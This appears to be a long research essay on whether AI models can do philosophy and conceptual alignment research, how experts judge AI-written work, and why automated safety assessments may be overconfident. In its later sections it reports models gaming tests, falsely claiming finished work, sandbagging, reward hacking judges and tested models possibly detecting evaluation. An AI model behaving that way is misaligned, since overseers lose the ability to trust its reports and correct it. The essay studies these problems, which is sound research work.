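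The experts should see the essays in random order, without knowing which stage they come from, and rate their overall quality before looking at any rubric. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, comparing 50 essays from each of two stages gives a standard error of about 0.05, enough to detect a difference of 0.1 with reasonable confidence. At 20 minutes per essay, those 100 ratings would take about 33 hours, which is practical for an occasional check but far too slow to provide the reward at every training step.

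Human raters can be fooled as well. Some researchers have reported an experiment in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters, but *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans* argues that bugs made the training unrealistic. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about normal training. Using new raters still seems wise, since the model has had no chance to learn their habits. But new raters who are also impressed by fluent prose would miss the same problem as the original raters.

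### Training on problems with known answers

Some of the skills used in philosophy can be trained on tasks that have correct answers. Carlsmith suggests that training in logic and mathematics, legal analysis or well-calibrated forecasting could help. A model that learns to check each step of a proof might also notice when an essay changes the meaning of "freedom" halfway through.

There is little evidence that training on mathematics improves conceptual work. Conceptual scores have risen along with general capability, but newer models also differ in size, pretraining text and human feedback, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of training on mathematics. The 2025 comparison of models with and without extended reasoning showed little sign of transfer.

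Developers may do better with checkable tasks that are closer to the conceptual question. For predictions about the distant future, Carlsmith suggests grading forecasts about the nearer future or periods that have already passed. He is less hopeful about this approach in philosophy, especially ethics, because nobody ever gets empirical feedback on the answers.

Expert ratings can also be used to train judges, because they give each judging task a verifiable answer. Liu and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges with 1 − (difference)² / 81, where the difference is between the judge's score and gpt-oss-120b's. The same formula would work with an expert's score instead. If the expert gave a critique 7 out of 9, a judge that answered 5 would get a reward of about 0.95, and one that answered 0 would get about 0.40. However, the judges that learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores, without seeing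 its reasoning, still led to reward hacking, so this approach may not be enough.

### The shortage of expert data

Collecting 164,000 human ratings, to match the number of training examples in Liu and colleagues' experiment, would take about 27,000 hours at ten minutes each, or nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person. A few hundred of LMCA's 2,140 ratings were enough to improve a judge considerably, but a judge needs more data to stay reliable when a model is trained against it. As the model changes, it will also produce kinds of essay that the original experts never rated.

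Recchia (2024), in *Should we just be building more datasets?*, argues for building more datasets for skills that help avoid serious mistakes, such as spotting false statements, recognising arguments that mislead by leaving things out, and noticing when small errors have added up to a wrong conclusion. He thinks fine-tuning is most likely to help when a task needs expert understanding that is scarce in the model's training text and the subject is narrow enough for people to assemble useful examples. Philosophy as a whole seems too broad for this, but objections to one family of arguments might be narrow enough.

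Recchia also suggests a way to produce some of the data automatically. A model inserts subtle errors into arguments known to be correct, and researchers keep the cases that fool the model itself. They then train it to recognise that something is wrong even when it can't find the exact mistake. For example, someone who solves an equation can tell that they made an error somewhere if they substitute their answer back in and the two sides don't match.

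The closest equivalent in philosophy might be testing an argument's conclusion against a clear case, or checking whether the same form of argument would prove something absurd. Researchers could also insert errors that experts agree on, like the misplaced "ought" in the Aunt Dahlia example, and have a program reward a critic for identifying the altered sentence. This would give the critic plenty of practice at finding definite mistakes, but little at deciding whether a disputed premise is plausible.

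The essay won a $3,000 prize in the competition that AI Impacts reported. Bradford Saad, a philosopher on the judging panel, liked that it identified work philosophers could already help with. Nguyen thought the direction promising, but objected that the essay didn't establish whether wisdom is a skill that more data would improve, and gave too little guidance on what the data should contain. Recchia leaves open whether skill at finding errors carries over between fields. He notes that a model might be very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic but not in philosophy or economics, and that people should know this before relying on its self-criticism.

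Given the shortage, it probably makes sense to spend some expert time rating the model's newest essays instead of building a larger fixed dataset.

### Whether human examples limit the model

A model that learns from human philosophy might only restate human positions. Go programs went beyond human play by practising against themselves, but this worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas no rule determines which of two models has won an argument about free will.

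Training a model to imitate how philosophers work might restrict it less than training it to imitate their conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI can plausibly mimic whatever enables people to know things about philosophy. If a model learned how philosophers construct counterexamples, it could apply the method to definitions that nobody has tested. Rewarding the model for work that human raters judge to be good could take it further than imitation, if people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. But raters may mark down an unfamiliar position because they don't yet see its appeal, and the model would then learn to avoid such positions.

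Carlsmith's goal of human-like philosophy allows models to reach conclusions that no human has reached yet, as long as humans would endorse the reasoning on reflection.

Researchers could test how much imitation limits a model by training it only on text from before a philosophical discovery. In 1963, for example, Edmund Gettier published cases of justified true beliefs that don't seem to be knowledge, which persuaded most philosophers to reject a popular definition of knowledge. If a model trained only on earlier text produced similar cases when asked to test the definition, it would have gone beyond the positions most philosophers held at the time. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text exists from before 1963, so the model might simply be too weak.

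## What expert readers found in AI-written philosophy and research

Experts can judge a model's philosophy more directly by reading a finished piece than by rating a single critique. They can then consider whether the question was worth asking and whether the argument holds together over many pages. Few people have done this under controlled conditions. In most published cases, the readers knew that a model had written the text, a person had supplied important ideas, or the only judge was the person who had prompted the model.

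### Early assessments

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking out the best. They then asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to identify his answer among the five. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. For two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

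This was one of the few blind tests, since the experts didn't know which answers came from the model. But they had to identify Dennett's answer, not the best one, so a model trained on his books could do well by restating arguments from them.

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, asking whether models were useful in their own work. Interviewees with little or no experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice. Some thought models could help with undergraduate teaching or with learning about a new topic. None was convinced that models could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking, and individual philosophers called them "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

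Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of what they call selfhood and initiative. The philosophers said their ideas usually start from something that puzzles or bothers them, often in conversation. A good colleague has views, remembers them and presses a point when the other person would rather move on. The models stayed neutral and waited for instructions, which is little help to someone who doesn't yet know what they want to say.

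These were opinions about models, not ratings of particular texts, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Some of the faults may also have come from training GPT-4 to be a polite assistant. A user can tell a current model to keep defending a position, but that doesn't make it identify a puzzle nobody has pointed out.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues had 16 philosophy scholars assess anonymised philosophical responses and discuss how their attitudes were changing. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they increasingly acknowledged its formal competence but narrowed what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking.

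The readers may have changed their standards to keep machines out, or they may have read so much competent prose with little substance that they came to value competence less. Researchers could test these explanations by having philosophers write down their standards in advance, then apply them to human and AI texts without knowing which is which.

### Judgements on AI-written research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on machine-learning research questions whose answers hadn't been published, so they couldn't recall them from a paper. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

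One would expect this if models are strongest where they can check their own work. An agent can see whether its program runs, but it gets no such signal about whether an experiment answers the question. However, there were only two cases, and the judges had already approached the questions in their own way, which made them unusually well qualified but may also have made them slower to accept a different approach.

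Machine-learning conferences now receive AI-written arguments as well as AI-run experiments. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Its rules allow authors to use AI in their research but require people to write most of the final text. The organisers decided to reject some submissions without review and to request evidence of substantial human engagement for 123 others, 12.7% of the total. They were judging who had written the papers, not how good they were, so the figure shows only that many submissions contain text suspected of being AI-written.

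### An article written mostly by Claude

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explains how he made it. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Goldstein compares his part to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student.

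In *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, an opinion piece for a Swedish philosophy magazine, Svensson (2026) describes the article as written entirely by an AI, which overlooks Goldstein's share. She also notes that he included a report on how he worked with Claude. The journal named him as the only author because its publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems to be listed.

The article is the clearest published success for AI-written philosophy, but it is unclear how much Claude contributed to that success. The thesis may be the most original part of a philosophy paper, and it takes an expert to notice errors. The editors also had an unusual reason to accept the article. They hoped to provoke debate about the nature of scholarship and about how prominently authors should disclose AI use, according to Linacre (2026) in *Philosophically speaking*. An editor with that aim might publish a paper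 they would otherwise have sent back for revision.

A more informative experiment would give the same thesis to Goldstein and to someone with no training in philosophy. Each would write a paper with the same model, and referees would read both papers without knowing how they were written. If the papers were about equally good, more of the credit should go to the model.

Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal then banned AI-authored work. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, announced the policy with an argument about what journals are for, so the ban isn't a judgment of the article's quality. Lazar does seem wary of how good such papers look. In Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), Lazar describes a world where AI systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", or write it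 in a single attempt. Other journals are still working out their policies, and editors of several leading ones plan to meet in New York in April 2027 to discuss a common response (Weinberg, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, 2026).

Referees have probably accepted other AI-assisted papers without knowing it. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He warns that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts. It could also include papers in which AI only polished a few paragraphs and the ideas are entirely human.

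The published papers also leave out the submissions that journals rejected. Strohmaier says that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. Comparing acceptance rates for AI-written and human-written submissions would give better evidence than counting published papers, but editors would need to know which submissions were AI-written.

### What philosophers report from their own use

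In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Matthew Braham describes having Claude mark answers of about 30 words from his ethics exam. Claude wrote model answers from his lecture scripts, drew up a marking scheme and applied it to 49 students' answers to one question. Braham concluded that Claude had marked better than he had, because he had missed points, favoured neat handwriting, and been lenient in some stretches and harsh in others.

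His account is more believable because it reflects badly on him. But the lecture scripts gave Claude almost an answer key, so the task was more like checking than philosophy.

Another commenter, Michel, had a worse experience when he asked Claude to locate a couplet from a famous epic poem. Claude named several wrong sources, and when he told it the right one, it invented the book and line numbers.

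A commenter called Meme had Claude work from a half-written paper to see whether the result would match what they had in mind. Meme found some of the reasoning hard to follow and had no confidence that it made sense at all. Meme would normally have assumed that a difficult passage by a human author was coherent and worth the effort. Jessie Ewesmont reported the same experience.

Experts judging AI-written philosophy may give up on a difficult passage that contains a good argument if they know a model wrote it, or supply a meaning that isn't there if they think a person did. Blind reading removes the prejudice against machines, but it doesn't stop readers from being too charitable. Asking them to restate the argument of each difficult passage would help, because two readers who restate it in incompatible ways have probably filled in a gap.

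The most ambitious claims come from developers. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, which he and Caleb Ontiveros are building to answer philosophical questions. It investigates sources, constructs arguments, examines objections and keeps the results for later inquiries. It lists each argument's premises and states separately how they support the conclusion, so a critic can accept every premise and still dispute the inference. The developers say they have a working prototype, so far limited to philosophical questions about AI research. The design could make weak inferences easier to find, but nobody outside the project seems to have published an assessment of its answers.

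### A comparison with encyclopedia ideas

None of these cases compares AI ideas with human ones under fixed rules. Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, designed a test that would. He described it in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events.

Pfau planned to recruit three judges in late 2025, each with a philosophy degree or studying for one. Each judge would read four summaries of less than a page. Three would describe ideas unfamiliar to the judge from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard reference work. The fourth would describe an AI-generated idea, which Pfau would choose with the previous judge's help to give the AI its best chance. The judge would rank the four ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of each one.

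A judge would pass the AI's idea by ranking it third or higher, and the AI would pass the test if at least two of the three judges did so. Its ideas had to be original, and the prompts could not include ideas from the same subfield. Each summary would describe earlier views so the judges could tell how creative the idea was. Pfau planned to hide which idea came from the AI, but the result would count even if a judge guessed.

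If the AI ideas were as impressive as the others, each would have a 3 in 4 chance of avoiding last place. The chance of passing with at least two of three independent judges would then be:

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 0.84

The market's forecast stood at 15%. If that was purely a forecast of the judges' rankings, it implied that each judge had about a 76% chance of ranking the AI idea last. The bettors therefore expected the AI ideas to be clearly worse. No outcome seems to have been published.

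The design's short summaries prevent a model from winning through fluent prose, and every judge has human ideas for comparison. But ideas reach the encyclopedia after philosophers have discussed them for years and forgotten most of their rivals, so an AI idea could come last in this test and still be as good as those in an ordinary journal article. Adding one recent, little-known human idea to each set would show how much the encyclopedia's selection raises the standard.

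### The AI Philosophy Competition

The largest planned assessment of whole essays is the first AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell and funded by Forethought. Its stated aim is to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI "in a way transparent to the philosophical ..." (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*).

Entrants may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. Models must do most of the writing, though people may give some guidance. Entrants must also submit a methodology report with each essay, explaining how they produced it. The judges are all philosophers, including David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran. The top three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can award another $5,000 for creative methods. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce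 the results at the end of January 2027.

Autonomous AI agents can enter too, but a human custodian, who can handle the submission without counting as the author, must give a real name and email address. An agent calling itself Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words, emailed Weinberg at the start of October because the custodian requirement was causing it trouble. Human involvement could therefore range from detailed supervision to almost none, and the judges will depend on the methodology reports to tell how much each entry had.

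The top prizes go to the best three essays, which could still be mediocre. The judges will also know that models wrote most of every essay, and they will have no ordinary human essays for comparison because the rules exclude them. It would be more informative if the judges said whether they would recommend the winners to a journal than if they only ranked them.

The winner may also be the best of many drafts. If so, it would show what people can get from current models with a lot of effort, but not what a philosopher should expect from one request.

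### Whether models produce anything original

Philosophy bloggers argued about AI-written philosophy in 2026. Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* set off one of the longest exchanges by attacking colleagues who use AI in their research.

Some philosophers doubt that models can produce anything new, given how models work. One commenter on Kaufman's post argues that language models produce statistically average text. The commenter compares them to a ball that rolls unpredictably around a game table but never leaves it, an image attributed to the ninth-century Chinese poet Du Mu.

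A mathematician who works in AI replied that this describes pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that follows, which has led to new and significant mathematics. But the mathematician couldn't think of a way to use reinforcement learning to make models good at philosophy. So the reply shows that a language model can produce something new, but not that one has done so in philosophy.

A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, also commenting on the post, suggests that originality in philosophy may require less than people assume. In Jimenez-Cordero's view, much of analytic philosophy consists of trying objections against a view until one works, or varying the view to see which objections it escapes. For example, philosophers know that behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave, has trouble with Hilary Putnam's "super-Spartans", who feel pain but never show it, even if they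 don't know which theory of the mind is true. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become better than people at this search because the main obstacle is the number of combinations.

That is plausible for generating combinations, but the searcher also has to recognise when an objection works. If good objections are very rare, most of those that even an accurate judge accepts will be bad. Someone also had to invent the super-Spartans before anyone could try them against other theories.

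Oliver Laas sets a higher standard in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a commentary for Estonian public radio. He thinks models may well raise questions and develop ways of understanding the world within the limits of their training data, but he leaves open whether they could produce something that can't be derived from it, such as a new philosophical school. Almost no human philosopher has founded a school either, so a model could fail this test and still contribute as much as most philosophers.

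The disagreement is partly about which of these standards to use. The evidence from expert readers doesn't settle the disagreement under any of the standards, because Goldstein supplied the thesis for Claude's article and Pfau's test has no known result.

### Whether technical areas favour models

Philosophers on both sides expect models to do better in the more formal parts of philosophy. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* notes that the contest's judges lean towards fairly technical areas. The blog jokes that departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists if the judges find AI-assisted work in formal epistemology (the study of rational belief using logic and probability) as good as unassisted work.

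The expectation is reasonable, because logic and parts of metaphysics and philosophy of science involve proofs. One commenter on Kaufman's post imagines AI discovering many small truths, such as that a certain theory has an unexpected consequence or that two modest claims are incompatible. A completed philosophy would then resemble a collection of logical systems, from which people could learn what follows from their starting points but not which starting points to accept. Leading models score almost perfectly on questions about what rival decision theories recommend, which suggests that they can already find some truths of this kind.

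A good proof can hide weak conceptual work, as in social choice theory, so judges could score the proof and the conceptual work separately. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI essays in technical and non-technical areas, so the advantage remains a prediction.

Kaufman's argument about beauty, value, obligation and virtue is harder to test. He says these all presuppose human feelings and perceptions, and he asks how software could help anyone understand what it can't feel. He may mean that AI essays on these subjects will be worse, which expert readers could check by reading essays without knowing who wrote them. But he may mean that an AI essay would lack value even if no reader could tell it from a human one. That would be a disagreement about what philosophy is for, which blind reading can't settle.

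### Whether the value lies in doing the thinking

Kaufman thinks philosophy is more like literature than science. Philosophers have disagreed about free will, morality and knowledge for millennia, and he doesn't expect them ever to agree on a body of truths. He thinks philosophy's lasting product is each thinker's distinctive voice and perspective, which philosophers develop by talking to one another, not "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT".

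David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, replies that the history looks like this only because of a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. These questions became part of science because people made so much progress on them, and only the unresolved questions still count as philosophy. This is a good answer to the claim that philosophical questions never get settled, but it is less convincing for ethics. Wallace himself thinks Kaufman's case is stronger there, though he counts the rejection of slavery as lasting progress.

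Wallace then asks why *Elbow Room*, Dennett's book on free will, is valuable. If its value lies in the process by which Dennett came to write it, AI can't do philosophy. If its value lies in its effect on readers, most of whom never met Dennett, the question is whether AI can write books that good. Wallace thinks AI definitely can't yet and probably won't soon, though he isn't confident in that prediction.

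In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that if AI would improve a paper, a scholar who refuses to use it is being irresponsible, unless its use has serious drawbacks. By "improve", he means that experts comparing the two versions blind would prefer the one written with AI. Bloom was responding to the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos, who asked why philosophy should differ from medicine, where a journal would be making a grave error if it rejected a cure for a deadly disease because an AI had found it. Some respondents answered that philosophy is more like a conversation or a game, and one compared using AI to looking up the day's Wordle answer.

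Bloom's blind comparison would make a good experiment. Philosophers could each finish two papers, one alone and one with AI, assigned at random, and experts could rate all of them. It wouldn't persuade the respondent who mentioned Wordle, because that person isn't looking for a better answer.

A commenter, whom a later reply identifies as Mitchell-Yellin, points out that the two sides may be answering different questions. A work of philosophy can have one value for the person who creates it and another for those who read it. An author may refuse AI help because the point is to work out the argument themselves, while a reader cares only whether the argument is good. These views are compatible, which seems to resolve much of the dispute, although journals still have to decide whose interests they serve.

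Readers may care who wrote a text because they have limited time and often know too little about the topic to check every detail. In the post that prompted Braham's comment, Eric Schwitzgebel, who had helped to build the Dennett model, argues that expert authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention. He says experts choose their words with a sensitivity that they may not notice themselves, while someone who merely approves a model's draft can let an approximate word pass. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but for these reasons he thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions.

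Dale E. Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of a paper's worth that knowing a human wrote it adds little. Schwitzgebel's argument would then apply more to unpublished drafts than to journal articles. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, arguing that papers vary greatly in quality even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but wasn't sure how much he should prefer a paper by a human he had never heard of to one by an AI.

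## Relying on conclusions that people cannot check directly

When readers give a paper more credit because an expert wrote it, they are relying on something besides the argument. They will have to do this more often if models produce work that is too long or too difficult to check step by step. A model's 300-page case that a new AI system is safe to use might contain thousands of claims, and a single false one could make the conclusion wrong. To decide whether to rely on the case, people need to know how the model usually behaves and what kinds of mistakes its reviewers miss.

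### Why a capable model may not deliver

Carlsmith discusses how people might fail to get expert-level alignment research from a model that is capable of producing it. He thinks this situation will probably arise, because he expects any AI that could escape human control to also be capable of such research.

Carlsmith spends most of his essay on failures of evaluation. Developers can train a model on evaluations of its work, and even if they don't, they need evaluations to tell whether a new prompt or tool has improved that work. Sycophancy and reward hacking make weak work look good. He adds a simpler problem he calls cluelessness, in which the evaluator reads the work and can't tell what to think of it.

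A shortage of data can also make training harder. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work for a model to learn from and few experts who can give feedback. Philosophy has centuries of examples, but hardly any expert ratings of the kind LMCA collects.

Developers may also put too little effort into the particular task. They often have to build the right tools and interface for it and fix whatever goes wrong in reinforcement learning. Companies have strong reasons to do this for programming, and probably weaker ones for philosophy. Carlsmith thinks people simply have to do the work of overcoming shortages of data and effort. A model with goals of its own might also deliberately do worse work than it could.

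Data and effort seem to matter for conceptual work. The experts who rated critiques for LMCA could already evaluate them before anyone trained Qwen 3.6-27B on those ratings, so a lack of data and effort probably explains at least part of the untrained model's poor judgement.

### Judging the work and judging its source

People can evaluate a piece of work by examining it, or by considering who produced it and how. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, but a reader who knows little physics has to rely on the authors' reputations and the review process.

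Most real evaluation mixes the two. In Carlsmith's main example, a police investigator asks Bob what he was doing on the night of a murder. Bob tells a detailed, consistent story, and the investigator believes him. The investigator relies partly on the story and partly on the assumption that Bob probably couldn't invent so much consistent detail. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same story would be much weaker evidence coming from him.

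Invented numbers can illustrate how much weaker the evidence is. Suppose an innocent person would tell such a story 80% of the time and an ordinary guilty person would tell one 5% of the time. If the investigator starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, the story raises the chance that Bob is innocent to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%. If a guilty Bob could always tell such a story, the chance would be 0.80 / (0.80 + 1), or about 44%.

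A clear, well-organised philosophical essay used to be decent evidence that its author had thought about the topic, because people found it hard to write one otherwise. Models can write such essays about arguments they have misunderstood, so clear prose is now weaker evidence of the thinking behind it.

Carlsmith also describes an employer who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee is trying to hide, so it is enough only if the employer has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Researchers often know their colleagues well enough to believe they are mostly trying to do good research. They have less such evidence about a model, so they have to examine its work more thoroughly.

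Researchers can get more evidence about the process by studying how a model's performance carries over from work they can check to work they can't. For example, they could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it did well, that would be some evidence that it could also solve problems of difficulty 3, where they can't check the answers. In philosophy, they might train a model to judge objections to one-page arguments, then test it on a few long texts that experts have studied for weeks. Researchers can also look at a model's written reasoning, or at the activity inside its network, for signs of how it reached an answer.

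Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman that relies almost entirely on the process that produces the conclusions. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways, find out which is best at answering verifiable questions, and ask that one about philosophy. But a method that works for verifiable questions may not work for philosophical ones. Two systems could also make equally accurate forecasts and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals, in which case people could not use their track records to choose between them.

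### Automating experimental research first

Carlsmith proposes to start by automating research that people can check by experiment. He thinks much of alignment research is no harder to evaluate than biology or physics, and experiments on AI models run at computer speed. If AI systems could do this work as well as top human experts, people could use a lot of it to improve their methods for evaluating conceptual research.

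In one experiment he suggests, physicists from other fields would try to reproduce recent string theory results with the help of an AI that hasn't seen them. If they succeeded, their method would have given them correct answers in a field where they couldn't judge the work on their own. For long-range forecasting, researchers could build a simulated society, have AI systems predict what will happen to it, and then run the simulation.

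In philosophy, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch the mistakes with AI help. This experiment is the closest to the real problem, but it only covers mistakes that somebody already knows how to make. A method could pass this test and still fail on a confusion that all philosophers share.

Carlsmith argues that building an AI to do conceptual research need not be circular, because people could build one without first doing a lot of conceptual research themselves, just as they could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics. He accepts that deciding whether such an AI is safe to use takes some conceptual work, because someone has to combine many kinds of experimental evidence into one judgement about risk.

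### Research that is convincing but wrong

The difficulty of that judgement is central to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent AI debate. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does much of the research needed to decide whether the next is safe. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that the estimate could be catastrophically overconfident even if no AI sabotages the research.

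Tasks can be crisp, such as proving a theorem, or fuzzy, with no clear criteria for success. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks easily. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how they know. The worrying tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An example might be deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a much more capable model.

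Many conceptual questions probably belong in this category, but the focus here is mistakes that all the judges share, which more ratings can't correct.

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think science recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. But if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may find out only after it has done serious harm.

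*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. The most direct way to learn whether a powerful system is safe is also the most dangerous, which is to use it and see what happens. Much of philosophy has a different problem. A mistaken theory of knowledge is unlikely to cause a disaster, but no later event will show that it is mistaken.

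Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find, partly because some will be unlike human errors. An AI that designs a test for hidden goals might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the tested model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia was also rather strange by human standards, because its own reasoning contained the refutation.

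Another problem is that training on human approval mainly removes the errors people notice. Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 flaws and reviewers can see 90 of them. If training removes 80 of the visible flaws and none of the others, 20 remain, and half of those are hidden from reviewers. The drafts are much better, but reviewers find almost 90% fewer flaws and may wrongly conclude that the hidden ones have become rarer too. Training could also add hidden flaws, as it did when a small model learned to get high scores by inventing policies that its judge believed.

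AI systems can also produce research faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Eventually the systems may use concepts that people don't have, and then reviewers would be unable to check the work however long they spent on it.

Bowkis and colleagues point to evidence that current models sometimes misrepresent their work. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that people fail to notice, and the researchers accept that many such errors are still easy to catch. But they predict that errors will become harder to catch as people give models work that is harder to verify.

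### Ten reviewers with the same blind spot

People often guard against errors by adding reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers, human or AI, each miss 30% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a particular serious flaw is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

Suppose that a tenth of serious flaws are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they all learned from the same data. Each reviewer still misses 30% of serious flaws overall if they miss about 22% of the others (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3). But the chance that all ten reviewers miss a given flaw is about 1 in 10, roughly 17,000 times higher than if their misses were independent.

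| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss a flaw, if their misses are independent | Chance if a tenth of flaws are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

With the shared blind spot, reviewers after the third add very little. Testing the reviewers separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since each misses 30% of flaws either way. Researchers would have to compare which flaws they miss. If someone planted 200 flaws, two independent reviewers would have about 18 misses in common, and two with the shared blind spot about 29. But this works only if some of the planted flaws fall in the blind spot, and the person who plants them may have the same one.

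A shared assumption can cause a similar problem when people combine research results. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each give evidence that the next AI system is safe, but all of them assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers were independent, the odds in favour of safety would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1.

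Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, that the papers are worthless if it is, and that their results don't change this 10%. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The overall assessment would be far too confident even if every paper were careful and correct about what follows from the theory. A reader who has ten arguments against Cohen should likewise check whether they all deny the same premise.

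Some shared weaknesses are hard to find even when people look for them. Bowkis and colleagues note that the flaws in a group of papers can be related even if those in any two of the papers are independent. Suppose papers A and B each have a 50% chance of being flawed, independently, and paper C is flawed if exactly one of them is and sound otherwise. You can't predict whether one paper is flawed from just one of the others, but you can work it out from both.

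### Possible remedies and replies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that people need to train AI systems to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks well, and that human approval is too unreliable a training signal. One alternative is to train on similar tasks that people can check. For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may learn the wrong thing, and nobody can directly measure how well its skill carries over to designing new tests.

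The other main option is scalable oversight, including debate and methods that divide a hard question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help as long as people judge the smaller questions better than the original one. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment is. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing methods have no good way to do this when the answers depend on each other.

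They suggest several ways to make progress:

- Have AI systems work on research questions that people answered after the systems' training data ended, so that researchers can check the results.
- Use tasks that experts can judge and beginners can't, and measure how much each oversight method helps the beginners.
- Test whether AI systems can make good predictions about sets of events that depend on each other.
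- Have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team use AI help to find them.
- Condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check, and score them by how well another AI can use them to predict the original conclusions.

The last suggestion would leave people with fewer results to combine, but the new studies could repeat an assumption that all the old ones shared. Asking an AI to pick the most important papers has a similar weakness, because people would have to trust its choice.

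Carlsmith's earlier essay offers some possible replies to this pessimism. Developers need AI systems that do alignment research only as well as top human experts, which is a lower standard than superhuman research and probably easier to evaluate. Companies also want AI to design products and plan business strategies, which gives them other reasons to improve evaluation in fuzzy areas. However, Carlsmith warns that they may do so too late, and that mistakes in other fields usually do less harm because, for example, a company can try again after a bad product launch.

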